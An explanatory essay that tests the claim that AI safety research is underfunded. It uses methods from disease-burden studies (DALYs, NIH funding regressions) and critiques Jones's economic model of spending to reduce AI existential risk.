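# Is AI Safety Research Underfunded? Testing the Claim with Methods from Disease-Burden Studies

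## How research money is compared with the harm it addresses

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Many people who work on AI, and some economists, think it gets too little money for the size of the risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited money, is titled *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, where "3 ooms" means three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, made a similar complaint in *专访张宏江*, an interview by 程 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

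Since the late 1990s, health researchers have tested similar claims that research on particular diseases is underfunded. They compare the research money for each disease with the harm the disease causes, and look for diseases that get much more or much less money than their harm would suggest. Part of this method also applies to AI.

### Why a spending ratio is not enough

People who think AI safety is underfunded often compare spending on safety with spending on capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two well-known figures of this kind. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligence over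 four years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came out of a meeting that Singapore organised so that investment in safety research would keep pace with capabilities. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares papers instead, and reports that safety research grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 at the venues it covers.

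None of these figures measures harm. Suppose a company spends $1 million on safety and $100 million on capability, a ratio of 1 percent. That may be plenty if its product is a spelling checker, but even a ratio of one third may be too low if the product could kill a large number of people. The company could also double the ratio without doing any more safety research, by halving its capability budget.

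Zhang's own comparison has the same difficulty. He recalled a professor at a meeting in Oxford who asked what share of research money for nuclear power plants goes to safety, and Cheng guessed 95 percent. The guess sounds reasonable because people know what a reactor accident can do, and Zhang then mentioned Chernobyl. The argument depends on the size of the potential harm, which someone has to estimate separately for AI.

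The Singapore Consensus sorts AI safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Much of this work addresses current harms such as cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. The largest sums in the funding debate, however, are based on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. People could use AI to make something like a highly lethal virus, or a superintelligent AI could itself become the threat. What counts as safety spending is also open to argument because, as Gan notes, safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and can advance it.

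### The disability-adjusted life year

To compare diseases, researchers need a unit of harm that covers both death and illness. Most use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, and a disease's burden is the total it costs a population in a year:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Researchers calculate the first term by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by the remaining life expectancy at that age. For the second, they multiply the number of people living with the condition by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

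Suppose a disease kills 10 people aged 60 in one year, each of whom would have been expected to live another 25 years. That makes 250 years of life lost, all counted in the year of the deaths. Another 500 people live with the disease throughout the year at a disability weight of 0.2, which adds 100 years lived with disability. The total burden is 350 DALYs. A disorder that kills nobody but affects 5,000 people at a weight of 0.07 has the same burden, although a count of deaths would put it at zero.

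Most burden figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which introduced the DALY. The study began in 1991 and at first covered 106 conditions in eight world regions (Bhutta, 2025, *Global Burden of Disease 2023*). The latest round, published as *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 collaborators, 2025), covers 204 countries and territories and uses more than 120,000 data sources for its estimates of disease and injury. It estimates the world's total burden in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs, including 193 million from ischaemic heart disease.

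These are modelled estimates, with a 95 percent interval for the world total of 2.57 to 3.08 billion, and each new round replaces all earlier ones. But they are based on death registers, surveys, hospital data and disease registries, which record people who have already died or fallen ill, and no such records exist for an AI catastrophe.

### How NIH reports its spending

The figures on research money usually come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's medical research agency. Since fiscal year 2008, NIH has used software to sort its projects into categories by matching the text of each project against lists of scientific terms. The system began with 215 public categories, and NIH (2026) reported spending in 332 for fiscal year 2025.

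The categories overlap by design. NIH counts the full cost of a project in every category that it fits. Its FAQ gives the imaginary example of a project called "Depression in older men with diabetes", which could fall under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. If the project cost $1 million, each of those four totals would rise by $1 million. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports in *National Institutes of Health* that an average project may fall into five or six categories. NIH officials told GAO that they had not designed the system to produce an unduplicated total for any one disease.

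A category total therefore shows how much research touches on a disease, and anyone who adds the totals will count much of the money several times. The categories also miss some research. Work on the blood-brain barrier, for instance, may help with cancer and infections without appearing under either. Changes in method can also look like changes in funding. NIH revised its reporting for 2025 to reduce double counting, and warns that some apparent decreases come from the revision.

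These tables are also an odd way to judge NIH's priorities. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2025) states that the agency does not expressly budget by category. Congress directs some money to particular diseases, but NIH mostly funds the proposals its reviewers rate highly and calculates the category totals at the end of the year. A disease can therefore receive little money without anyone having decided that it should.

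### The standard test, step by step

The simplest way to compare research money with burden is by shares. Under the fair-share principle, each disease should get research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. Park, Woolhiser and colleagues (2026) applied this principle in *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding*, assuming that a disease responsible for 25 percent of the DALYs from skin disease should get 25 percent of NIH's skin research money. They then divided each disease's actual share of the money by its expected share. Melanoma caused 9.75 percent of the burden and received 38.19 percent of the money, a ratio of 3.92, while dermatitis caused 19.98 percent and received 11.03 percent, a ratio of 0.55.

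Psoriasis was the most underfunded disease, receiving less than 1 percent of its expected NIH funding. Yet drug companies had put substantial money into psoriasis, and new drugs had transformed its treatment. Park and colleagues left out company money, as most such studies do, so their ratio measures only neglect by NIH and may overstate how neglected a disease is overall.

The more common test is a regression, which estimates how funding in fact varies with burden. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, ran one for 46 diseases and NIH spending in 2019. They began by taking the logarithm of both quantities, because the raw numbers are extremely uneven. Ischaemic heart disease cost Americans about 8.9 million DALYs that year, and tuberculosis about 25,000. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios,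 so the step from $10 million to $20 million is as long as the step from $1 billion to $2 billion, and a handful of giants no longer dominates the result. They then fitted the straight line that lies closest to the 46 points:

ln(funding) = a + b × ln(burden)

Here *a* sets the height of the line and *b* its slope. Because funding and burden are both in logarithms, the slope is an elasticity, the percentage difference in funding that goes with a 1 percent difference in burden. Ballreich and colleagues found a slope of 0.546. A disease with twice the DALYs of another therefore tends to get about 1.46 times the money, and one with ten times the DALYs only about 3.5 times.

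Under the fair-share principle, the slope would be 1. With a slope of 0.546, a disease that causes more harm gets less money per DALY than one that causes less, even when both lie on the line. The line summarizes how NIH spends, so a disease can lie on it and still be far from its proportional share. The line also compares different diseases in the same year, so the slope alone does not establish that NIH would spend more on a disease if it grew worse.

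Researchers use a separate measure, R², for how closely the points gather around the line. It is the share of the variation in (logged) funding that the line accounts for. R² would be 1 if every disease lay on the line and 0 if burden did not help predict funding. An earlier analysis of 1996 spending found an R² of 39 percent, and Ballreich and colleagues found 29 percent (0.292). The other 71 percent in their analysis could come from lobbying, habit, promising science or faulty data. A low R² could therefore reflect a badly run budget or a funder with good reasons to consider factors other than burden.

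The last step is to calculate each disease's residual, which is its actual funding minus the funding the line predicts from its burden. Researchers call a disease with a large positive residual overfunded and one with a large negative residual underfunded. Both labels are relative to the other diseases in the sample.

HIV/AIDS and eating disorders lie far apart on this measure. In 2019, Americans lost 415,326 DALYs to HIV/AIDS and 261,295 to eating disorders, a ratio of about 1.6. Raising 1.6 to the power of 0.546 gives roughly 1.3, so the line predicts 1.3 times as much money for HIV/AIDS. NIH spent $3,037 million on HIV/AIDS and $11 million on eating disorders, a ratio of about 276. The actual funding ratio was therefore more than 200 times the predicted one.

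Some studies express the residual in dollars. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, an analysis of 2006 spending on 29 conditions, put AIDS $2,474 million above its expected funding and depression $719 million below. Dollar gaps are easier to picture, but they can hide the neglect of a disease with a small expected budget, because its deficit cannot exceed that budget even if it gets almost nothing.

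### Dividing a budget and setting its size

The regression cannot show that all diseases get too little research money, because the fitting procedure places the line so that the residuals add up to zero. If Congress doubled the research money for every disease, every point on the chart would rise by ln 2, and so would the fitted line. The slope, the R² and the residuals in logarithms would not change. A disease that had received half of its predicted funding would still receive half, because both amounts would have doubled. The simpler test has the same limit, since shares always add up to 100 percent.

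The standard test, a regression across diseases, can show how well a funder divides a budget but not whether the whole budget is large enough. Some people who call AI safety underfunded mean that governments or foundations give it less than they give to other risks with similar expected harm. Disease-burden methods can test that claim if someone can supply a burden figure for AI. Others mean that society should spend far more on AI safety and take the money from consumption or capability research. The regression cannot settle that claim because it leaves out what people would otherwise have bought with the money.

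For questions about size, economists put a price on the harm. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in the risk of death, not what they would pay to save a named person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

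Jones applies the same price to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Since that sum buys protection for the rest of a person's life, Jones spreads it over the 10 to 20 years in which the catastrophe might happen, which gives 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Agencies normally apply the $10 million figure to much smaller risks. The 5 to 10 percent is also an upper figure, because Jones then has to adjust it for how much the spending would reduce the risk.

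Besides the price of a life, the calculation therefore needs the probability of the catastrophe and the effect of extra research on that probability. Disagreement over AI safety funding is largely about these two numbers. Jones and those who share his view hold that even a small risk would justify far more funding than there is now. Others hold that funding should depend on what research can achieve and not on the size of the risk, so a grave danger that more research would barely reduce should have low priority for extra money. A third group holds that nobody can yet give the risk a usable number, so any funding target based on one is premature.

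## What studies of disease burden and research funding found

The disagreement about AI safety funding is partly about whether funding should match the size of a risk. Researchers can measure the harm from diseases fairly well, yet they find that research funding is only loosely related to it.

In the mid-1990s, members of Congress complained that NIH did not match its spending to the burden of each disease. Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe tested this complaint in a 1999 paper on 29 common conditions. Later researchers used the paper as their model. It compared NIH's spending in 1996 with several measures of burden from 1994, because officials planning a budget must rely on slightly outdated figures.

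Gillum and colleagues repeated the study ten years later in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, where they also summarize the original results. Funding had no relation to the number of new cases of a disease each year or the number of people living with it. It had a weak positive relation to deaths and years of life lost. Its strongest relation was to DALYs, which accounted for 39 percent of the variation in funding.

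AIDS stood far above the line. In 2006 dollars, NIH spent $1,664 million more on it than its burden predicted. Breast cancer came next with a surplus of $346 million, followed by diabetes with $197 million. Depression had the largest shortfall, $178 million, ahead of perinatal conditions (those around birth), stroke and injuries. Sixteen of the 29 conditions fell below the line, by $962 million in total, so the surplus for AIDS alone was larger than all the shortfalls together. (Dollar gaps need not cancel out when researchers fit the line on logarithms.)

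### What NIH said it was aiming for

Congress also asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, to review how NIH sets its priorities. The Institute of Medicine's *Scientific Opportunities and Public Needs* (1998) endorsed five criteria, which the committee took from a booklet that NIH had published the year before:

- public health needs
- the scientific quality of the research
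- the potential for scientific progress
- a diverse portfolio
- support for training, equipment and facilities

Only the first of these involves burden. The committee wanted NIH to collect better data on burden, but it did not expect a simple relationship between burden and funding, because "health problems are not equally ripe for research advances".

There is also no one obvious way to measure public health needs. The National Academies' chapter *Criteria for Priority Setting* quotes NIH's examples. If NIH allocated funding by number of deaths, it would neglect mental illness and arthritis, and if it used economic cost, it would spend a great deal on Alzheimer's disease and little or nothing on sudden infant death syndrome. NIH had not explained how it combined such measures or how it weighed them against scientific promise.

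The portfolio criterion also affects the slope of the line. NIH tries to put some money into every area of health research because nobody can predict where the next advance will come from. A funder that gives every field a minimum will tend to spend more per DALY on small diseases than on large ones, even if it takes burden into account. So there is no official R² or slope against which to judge the 39 percent, and NIH never aimed for a value of 1.

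### Ten years later

Gillum and colleagues applied the same test to NIH's spending in 2006, again for 29 conditions, and found that DALYs accounted for 33 percent of the variation. They also tried to find a better measure, testing hospital stays, hospital charges, doctor visits, worldwide burden, and projections of burden for 2015 and 2030. None improved on current American DALYs, and once DALYs were in the model, no other measure of burden added anything.

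Gillum and colleagues concluded that funding had become less well aligned with burden since 1996, but the evidence for a decline is weak. With only 29 diseases, a drop from 39 to 33 percent could easily be chance. NIH also changed its accounting around 2007, and applying both methods to that year gave an R² of 0.34 under the old method and 0.27 under the new one. The accounting change thus lowered the result by 7 percentage points, slightly more than the 6-point drop over ten years. Basic science, which makes up about 55 percent of NIH's spending, adds further noise because much of it is not tied to a particular disease.

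The order of the diseases was more stable. In both years, AIDS had the largest surplus and depression had the largest shortfall. Most conditions below the line in 1996 were still below it. Perinatal conditions were an exception. They moved from $124 million below the line to $297 million above it because their DALYs fell by 55 percent while their funding grew about as fast as the NIH budget as a whole.

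Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013) found a strong and statistically significant relationship between NIH's spending on 107 diseases in 2008 and both deaths and hospitalizations. Gillum and colleagues, by contrast, had found that deaths accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in funding, and could not rule out chance. These results are compatible, because a sample of 107 diseases can reveal a relationship that would remain uncertain in Gillum's sample of 29, and a statistically significant relationship can still have a low R². *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* (Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for 96 diseases between 2000 and 2019, with 1 percent more deaths associated with only 0.25 percent more NIH funding.

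Sampat and colleagues also separated NIH's awards by type and found some evidence that funding for clinical trials follows disease burden more closely than other funding does. A likely reason is that scientists propose most basic research themselves, often without one disease in mind, whereas a trial tests a treatment for a named condition. Congress and patient groups can therefore ask for more trials on a disease more easily than for more basic discoveries about it. Sampat and colleagues call these trial awards "safety valves". If they are right, an overall R² combines two kinds of spending, one more responsive to need than the other.

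### Past budgets predict funding better than burden does

Gross, Powe and Anderson returned to the question with Jeromie Ballreich more than twenty years after their first paper. The new study covered 46 diseases, which accounted for 68 percent of American DALYs in 2019 and 60 percent of NIH's spending. Its main advance was to compare two years, 2008 and 2019, which let the researchers examine what happened to a disease's funding when its burden changed.

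They fitted five models of NIH funding in 2019, all on logarithms:

| What the model uses to predict funding in 2019 | R² |
|---|---|
| Burden in 2019 | 0.29 |
| Burden in 2008 | 0.28 |
| Health care spending on the disease in 2016 | 0.25 |
| NIH funding in 2008 | 0.88 |
| All four | 0.89 |

A disease's funding in 2008 predicted its funding in 2019 about three times as well as its burden did. If one disease had received twice as much as another in 2008, it typically received about 1.9 times as much in 2019. Once past funding was in the model, burden and health care spending added almost no predictive power, and neither was statistically significant. Ballreich and colleagues found a similar result over 23 years when they used 1996 funding to predict 2019 funding for the 29 diseases in the 1999 paper.

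The fact that past funding predicts 2019 funding does not yet show that NIH ignores burden, because burden also persists. Heart disease, for example, was a leading cause of lost health in both 2008 and 2019. This persistence is why 2008 burden predicts 2019 funding nearly as well as 2019 burden does. Even if NIH had matched its funding to burden perfectly in both years, past funding would have been an excellent predictor. Testing whether NIH responds to burden therefore requires looking at diseases whose burden changed.

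Here the relationship almost disappears. The correlation between the change in a disease's burden and the change in its funding was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of the larger movements, with funding adjusted for inflation, were these:

| Disease | Change in share of US DALYs, 2008–2019 | Change in NIH funding, 2008–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use disorders | +58% | +25% |
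| Liver cancer | +26% | +11% |
| Prostate cancer | +10% | −30% |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | +4% | +352% |
| Leukaemia | −6% | +255% |
| Tuberculosis | −11% | +167% |
| HIV/AIDS | −40% | −19% |
| Sudden infant death syndrome | −44% | −71% |

Funding for several diseases did change in line with their burden. NIH spent more on drug use disorders as overdoses and addiction grew, and less on HIV/AIDS as its burden fell. But HIV/AIDS still received 7.7 percent of NIH's money in 2019, when it accounted for 0.4 percent of the burden, and funding for leukaemia and tuberculosis increased without a corresponding rise in their measured burden.

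The effect of changes in burden was not statistically significant in the model with all four predictors, but this does not establish that NIH ignores changing needs. The model's best estimate is that a 1 percent rise in burden since 2008 went with 0.55 percent more funding, with a margin of error running from slightly below zero to well above 1. Forty-six diseases over eleven years are too few to tell whether NIH ignores changes in burden or adjusts funding in full proportion to them. The correlation of 0.08 between changes in burden and changes in funding is more informative. Even at the upper end of its margin of error, about 0.36, changes in burden would account for only 13 percent of the variation in funding changes, so most of that variation had other causes.

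### Why budgets persist

Ballreich and colleagues think the most important reason may be that scientists and NIH staff spend years becoming expert in one disease and have reason to argue for its funding. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, add that laboratories that win grants tend to keep winning them throughout their leaders' careers, while newer laboratories that study a growing problem struggle to catch up.

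NIH's procedures worked in the same direction, at least in the 1990s. According to the National Academies chapter, panels of scientists reviewed the proposals in each field, and NIH funded the same percentage of proposals from every panel. Fields that already had many scientists submitted many proposals, so they kept their share of the budget until NIH reorganized the panels.

Ballreich and colleagues doubt that money stays with some diseases because the science there remains promising, which is one of NIH's five criteria. Promising areas should change as science advances, and they find it hard to believe that the relative chances of a breakthrough across diseases were the same in 2019 as one or two decades earlier. They had no direct measure of scientific promise, though, so this argument rests on plausibility. They also had rough evidence that the pattern does not come only from grants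 NIH had already promised. When Congress gave NIH extra money through its 2009 economic stimulus law, outside the normal budget process, NIH distributed it among the 46 diseases much as it distributed its regular budget.

Comparing funding with burden is also complicated because research can reduce burden. HIV/AIDS looks overfunded partly because treatments developed through earlier research have cut its death toll. A successful programme will therefore come to look overfunded if its budget stays the same. That may be a good reason to move the money elsewhere, but it does not show that the money was badly spent. Ballreich and colleagues could not measure how much past funding had changed the burden of each disease.

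The pattern can also change suddenly. NIH's spending on Alzheimer's and other dementias rose from $530 million in 2008 to $2,398 million in 2019, adjusted for inflation. That increase equals 86 percent of the net growth in funding for all 46 diseases. Dementia's share of DALYs hardly changed, so burden does not explain the increase. Carter and Gevorkian attribute most of it to Congress's 2016 decision to direct more money to Alzheimer's research. The money arrived so fast that NIH staff were overburdened, and some scientists added a mention of Alzheimer's to grants that had little to do with it. Lobbying may also account for some of the other gaps.

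If other funders behave like NIH, a better estimate of the risk from AI would not by itself bring much more money to AI safety research. The field's current funding would predict its future funding better than the risk estimate would, unless a legislature or a large donor intervened, as Congress did for Alzheimer's.

### Why one study found 29 percent and another less than 3

Carter and Gevorkian also ran the standard comparison, for 27 diseases and 13 years between 1994 and 2019. They report an R² below 0.03 and conclude that the relationships between funding and burden are "mostly nonexistent". Ballreich and colleagues had found an R² of 0.29 for one of the same years. Both teams took their recent data from NIH's category tables and the Global Burden of Disease database, so the tenfold difference must come from something in the method.

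The choice of burden measure does not explain the difference in results, because Carter and Gevorkian tried five measures and DALYs, which Ballreich and colleagues used, did best. The studies differ in two other ways. Carter and Gevorkian used each disease's percentage of the total, without taking logarithms. They also had a shorter list of diseases, and HIV/AIDS had a very large effect on their results. When they left it out, the average R² for DALYs rose from less than 0.03 to 0.13, ranging from 0.05 to 0.23 depending on the year.

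The data that Gillum and colleagues published for 2006, which Carter and Gevorkian reused, make it possible to separate the two effects. For the same 29 conditions, the R² between DALYs and funding comes out as follows:

| | With AIDS | Without AIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Raw figures | 0.006 | 0.08 |

Gillum and colleagues report the 0.35 as 0.33, after the usual correction for a small sample. Most of the gap comes from the choice between raw figures and logarithms. On raw figures, AIDS is so far from every other disease that the relationship nearly disappears, and even without AIDS, R² is only 0.08. On logarithms, AIDS is one unusual point among 29, and removing it changes little.

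The scale matters in the 2019 data too, although the list of diseases also plays a part. Ballreich and colleagues report a simple correlation of 0.34 between raw DALYs and raw funding, or an R² of 0.12. Taking logarithms raises the R² to 0.29. The remaining gap, from 0.12 down to less than 0.03, must come largely from the choice of diseases. Drug use disorders are probably an important part of it. They have a very large burden and a very large budget, and they are on the list of 46 diseases but not on the older list of 29 from which Carter and Gevorkian drew theirs. Removing them from the 46 cuts the raw R² by more than a third, to about 0.07. Park and colleagues compared raw shares for 15 skin diseases and found a correlation of 0.32, or an R² of 0.10, which is close to the other results on that scale.

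Both scales are valid, but they measure different things. The logarithmic scale compares ratios, and it shows a moderate tendency for diseases with larger burdens to have larger budgets. The raw figures are also useful because they show where most of the money went. In 2006, AIDS received 24 percent of the money for the 29 conditions and caused about 2 percent of their DALYs, a mismatch that looks modest on a logarithmic scale. Even so, "mostly nonexistent" is too strong for DALYs, because Carter and Gevorkian found a statistically significant correlation in 9 of the 13 years when they excluded HIV/AIDS.

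This problem would be worse in a comparison that included AI risk. The estimated burden of AI risk could be far larger than that of any disease, or close to zero, depending on the probability someone assigns to a catastrophe. If the comparison used raw figures, that single data point could determine the result.

### Research around the world

NIH mainly funds research on the diseases of one rich country, the United States. In the 1990s, the Global Forum for Health Research drew attention to the rest of the world with the phrase "10/90 gap", meaning that only 10 percent of the world's health research money went to diseases that caused 90 percent of the world's disease burden. Researchers have since disputed the evidence for those exact numbers, but they broadly agree that many diseases of poor countries get little research relative to the harm they cause.

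Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts*, examined how this mismatch has changed. No worldwide table of research spending by disease goes back far enough, so they counted scientific papers. They used a language model to match the subject terms that librarians attach to medical papers with the disease categories of the Global Burden of Disease study. The model classified 95 percent of papers correctly when checked against terms for cardiovascular disease that two cardiologists had matched by hand. The older method, which relies on hospital diagnosis codes, was correct for 67 percent. The final data cover 6.7 million papers published between 1999 and 2021 and contain 8.6 million links between a paper and a disease, since one paper can concern several diseases.

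For each year, the researchers compared each disease's share of the papers with its share of the world's DALYs, and combined the differences into a single measure of divergence. The measure would be zero if the two shares matched for every disease. It fell by about half between 1999 and 2019.

This improvement came from changes in disease burden rather than from research policy, while the distribution of research stayed nearly the same for twenty years. Schmallenbach and colleagues tested this by first holding each disease's share of the papers at its 1999 level and letting only the burden change. The divergence fell almost exactly as it had in reality. When they instead held the burden at its 1999 level and let only the research change, the divergence did not fall at all.

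Suppose a disease causes 10 percent of the world's burden and gets 3 percent of the papers. If its share of the burden falls to 5 percent, the gap shrinks from seven points to two without any extra papers. Something similar happened with gut infections, respiratory infections, maternal and newborn disorders, and malnutrition, which have declined mostly in poorer regions. Chronic diseases, by contrast, became a larger share of the world's burden. Cardiovascular disease's share grew by about 4 percentage points, while its share of research stayed about the same. Sub-Saharan Africa was the only region that increased its relative research effort on the four declining problems, which together still caused more than half of its burden in 2019.

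Schmallenbach and colleagues also tested whether research adjusts to burden after a delay. They compared the burden in each year with the research published ten years later, and again found no sign of adjustment. The result was the same for basic, applied and clinical research, which seems to conflict with Sampat and colleagues' result for clinical trials. But the two studies measure different things. Sampat and colleagues compared dollars across diseases in a single year, and trials could have fitted burden better than other research in 2008 without adjusting any faster afterwards.

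Paper counts are an imperfect measure of funding, because a large trial and a short case report each count once. Treatments and vaccines from earlier research may be part of the reason infectious diseases declined, but the test cannot detect this because it measures only how research was divided among diseases. It does show that the distribution of research worldwide, not only at NIH, barely changed during two decades of large changes in disease.

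### The surge of research on COVID-19

COVID-19 was the main exception. The Global Burden of Disease study counts it under respiratory infections and tuberculosis, a category whose share of the world's DALYs rose from about 8 percent in 2019 to 13 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021. Over the same two years, the category's share of disease research rose from 3 percent to between 12 and 14 percent.

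In 2020, scientists from many disciplines turned to COVID-19 within months. The speed of this change counts against the usual explanations for why research is slow to move. These are that scientists are reluctant to give up programmes they have spent years on, and that new specialists take a long time to train. Both may still hold in ordinary times. Schmallenbach and colleagues give much of the credit for the fast response to funders, who made money available quickly and for a specific purpose. NIH may have reacted similarly to an earlier shock. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the SARS outbreak that followed, its infectious disease institute began a large programme against bioterrorism. Gillum and colleagues suggest that this helped to move pneumonia from below the line in 1996 to above it in 2006.

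For AI safety, these cases are only partly encouraging. They suggest that researchers can change topics quickly when a danger becomes obvious and someone pays for the work. But the surge in COVID-19 research began after people had started to die. Even before the pandemic, in 2019, respiratory infections and tuberculosis received less than half the research that their share of the disease burden would have implied. Most laboratories could also keep working during the pandemic, which lasted long enough for their results to be useful. The people most worried about AI fear a catastrophe in which researchers might be unable to work and any results might come too late.

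## The case that AI safety research is far underfunded

The best-known economic argument that AI safety is underfunded also starts from COVID-19. Jones points out that the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP during a pandemic with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk from AI higher than that, so a comparable effort to reduce it could be worthwhile. Jones gives the comparison little weight, since nobody showed that 4 percent was the right amount. But in an earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow, Americans would have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

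The argument does not require pessimism about AI. "You don't have to believe the probability is 90%," Jones told Gilson. The main calculation uses a risk of 1 percent, well below the median answers of 5 and 10 percent in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites.

### Jones's model, step by step

The model has two periods. In the first, which lasts about ten years, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, meaning any spending that lowers the risk. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as *x* rises. If that does not happen, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life, which has the value *V*. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

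u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, from consumption, and β discounts the future slightly. The person is selfish and places no value on future generations.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar of mitigation is worth exactly as much as the last dollar of consumption. If it were worth more, the person should move another dollar into mitigation. Economists call this the first-order condition:

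u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Jones then rearranges the condition, writing *s* for the share of income that goes to mitigation:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is an elasticity, here the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious value. The risk is 1 percent. The value of life is about 180, because $10 million is roughly 180 times what the average American consumed in 2023 ($56,000). The product is

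0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on mitigation. This is only a rough guide, because effectiveness and the remaining risk both depend on how much society already spends. The 0.01 is also a guess. In the slides for Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a response by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, two question marks stand above the step that uses it.

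### What Jones assumes the money can buy

For a fuller answer, Jones needs a formula for how the risk responds to spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αNx)

The risk without mitigation is δ₀, which is 1 percent in the baseline. Money can remove only a share φ of it, which Jones sets at one half, so a risk of 0.5 percent remains however much society spends. *N* is the number of people who pay, and α determines how fast the removable half shrinks. Jones sets α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on mitigation. In the baseline, ξ is also one half, so a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent.

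Jones chose these values and did not estimate them from data, because no data exist on how spending changes the risk of an AI catastrophe. The paper deals with this by trying many values. In the baseline, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
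|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The catastrophe would come after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the removable share from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

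One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones made the more modest claim that $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of GDP, is straightforward to justify.

### When the best choice is to spend nothing

Mitigation is not worth any money when even the first dollar of it is worth less than a dollar of consumption. Setting *x* to zero in the first-order condition and simplifying gives Jones's test for this case:

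ξ × T × WTP < 1

*T* is the length of the first period in years. WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of removing all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. People have less life left at the end of a ten-year period, so Jones lowers the value of a life from 180 to 120 years of consumption. WTP is then 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP, and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Since 3 is well above 1, some spending is worthwhile.

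The left side drops below 1 if any of three inputs is much smaller. It is 0.6 if the removable share is 10 percent instead of 50, or if a year's GDP would remove only 10 percent of the removable risk. It is 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1 percent. So even in this model, it is best to spend nothing on AI safety if the risk is tiny or if money can do little to reduce it.

However, the test compares what ten years of spending would achieve, on the left side, with the cost of a single year, the 1 on the right. If both sides cover the same length of time, *T* drops out and the baseline gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This is less than 1, so the best choice is then to spend nothing.

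A calculation confirms this. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. That is $34 million for each expected life saved, while Jones values a life at $10 million. The recommended budget also costs more than its benefits are worth. At 15.8 percent of GDP a year, it adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP over the decade, but removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP.

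The error also affects the numerical results. With the full ten years of costs included, optimal spending is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5 percent of GDP. Most of the simulations would also give zero. Heavy spending is still optimal in the model if the risk is larger. For a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so optimal spending is 8.3 percent of GDP for a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent of GDP for a risk of 10 percent. These two risks are the median answers in the survey. Jones's claim that a 1 percent risk is enough, even for selfish people, does not follow from the baseline assumptions.

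### How effective the spending would have to be

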